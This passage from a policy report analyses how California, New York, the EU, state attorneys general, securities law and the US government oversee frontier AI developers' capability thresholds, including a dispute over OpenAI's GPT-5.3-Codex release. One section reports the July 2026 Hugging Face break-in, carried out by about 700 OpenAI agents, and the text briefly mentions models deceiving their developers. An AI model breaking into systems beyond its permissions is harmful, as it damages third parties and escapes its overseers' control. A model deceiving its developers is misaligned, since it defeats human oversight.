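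When a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, which would let an investigator compare the two versions.

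SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception would probably protect a developer that honestly underestimated a model's capabilities after careful testing, but it would not protect one that hid a bad test result.

The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the fine itself is a weak deterrent. An investigation and the publicity around it would probably worry a developer more.

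A developer can also change its framework without the state's approval, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends laws of this kind as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a weaker one against having a regulator approve changes to a company's thresholds.

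New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to SB 53.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories define their own risk tiers and explain to the EU's AI Office, in a report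 on each model, why they consider the risk acceptable. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, within the code's requirements |
| What the authorities receive | Summaries of internal-use risks, and incident reports | Incident reports and company disclosures | A detailed report on each model from signatories, and incident reports |
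| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | None | None | The European Commission can restrict or recall it |

The EU's penalties are the only ones in the table that could seriously hurt a large developer. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, for example for giving the Commission misleading information. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026 but does not appear to have announced any. California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 either.

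### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but explained in the system card that it was being cautious because it "cannot rule out the possibility".

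The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had agreed.

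OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The watchdog's argument is stronger, because the framework lists the safeguards as a requirement at the High level, and OpenAI published its narrower reading only when it released a model that would otherwise have needed them.

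OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but concluded from substitute tests that the model lacked it. If OpenAI had used the cautious standard for both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of when they were required.

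Whether OpenAI broke the law is less clear. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false statements but not for failing to comply with a framework, so an honest misreading might not be a defence. A court could still accept OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling has followed.

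Three months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its companion document for legal compliance. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and says it omits, among other things, the promise to stop development when a model reaches Critical and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If OpenAI had kept developing Astra without specifying adequate safeguards, it would have broken its own policy but perhaps not the law.

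Anthropic also addresses its legal duties in separate documents and calls its scaling policy voluntary. The ban on misleading statements should still apply to what both companies tell the public about managing catastrophic risk, but a developer can now choose which of its promises California can enforce.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more power over OpenAI, because a nonprofit controls it. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". An attorney general can therefore sue on humanity's behalf if OpenAI's directors neglect its mission.

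Both states set conditions before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The most important requires directors of the business to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. This should cover decisions about whether a model has reached a dangerous capability level, but outsiders can't be sure because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

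The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires senior OpenAI executives to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before changes such as a sale of control, and the office can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review them. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. The agreement does not require OpenAI to give notice of a capability rating or a model release, or to pay for experts to examine its models. The attorney general could ask about Astra at a quarterly meeting, but would have to know which questions to ask.

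The agreement also protects the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases. The committee has used its authority to slow launches. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had earlier declined to discuss this, but he testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said there had been no pushback. This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives propose, although it is not known which models it delayed or why.

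Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also warns that the committee could be biased towards faster releases, because the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed how these powers work after something goes wrong. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of OpenAI's agents were involved, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and shut it down, KQED reported. Yet the state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic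 damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Fifteen attorneys general had written to Altman in August. Alabama also issued a subpoena and asked for the names of staff who had raised safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those staff could be valuable witnesses, but giving their names to a government may make their colleagues hesitate to raise concerns.

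These investigations concern an incident, and no state is publicly known to have challenged a capability rating. Investigators could still obtain internal records showing how OpenAI decides on its ratings, which they could not have obtained under SB 53 alone.

### What a prospectus adds

Investors can punish a false statement about a threshold more heavily than California can. Anthropic filed its prospectus under the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 of that law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive. Directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show they investigated properly.

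Suppose Anthropic had misstated its position on the threshold and its shares had fallen from the offering price of $83 to $63 when the truth came out. Buyers could claim up to $20 a share, or $200 million for every 10 million shares, which is 200 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused part of the fall.

A threshold finding is largely an opinion, and the law is more lenient on opinions than on statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had kept its October sentence saying that it had designated no models over the threshold, while it expected future models to double the pace of progress, investors could have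 argued that the sentence was literally true but misleading. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it reads when it takes effect, so Anthropic removed this particular risk by amending the sentence before the sale.

Regulators don't verify any of this, and the prospectus carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon" its accuracy. Buyers of the shares can recover only money they have lost. If a company wrongly reported that its models were below a threshold, and its shares rose when the truth emerged, shareholders would have little to sue for, however much danger the public had faced. Securities law therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to be accurate about thresholds when investors would dislike the truth than when they would welcome it. OpenAI may soon face the same rules, as it reportedly plans to sell shares in 2027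 or sooner.

### When the US government overrode the companies

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company had judged fit for release. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

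An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that it creates a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a developer that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market will hesitate to refuse a voluntary request.

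The government's intervention showed that it can overrule a company's judgment of its own model. But the intervention was less open than the company procedures it overrode. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their thresholds, name the people who decide and release at least some of their evidence. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what a model must do to fail, or how sure officials have to be. Officials can also have motives of their own, and the same administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military and surveillance uses of its models.

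### What the pending bills would change

Three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would give the federal government clearer legal authority to intervene. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers would probably keep most of their freedom to define what counts as safe.
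- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give the regulator the final release decision.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties through unintended actions.

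Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

The bills differ most in who has to prove what. If evaluators think a model has a 30% chance of being over a threshold, as in the earlier example, a regulator with the power of prior approval could keep it off the market until the developer produced better evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose in court and the release would go ahead. Prior approval is safer if regulators are competent and quick, but otherwise it could keep useful models from the public for months.

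Evaluators inside the companies could see evidence while a model was still in training and would not need an invitation. But they might arrive late, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in November, it would grow 32-fold in that time.
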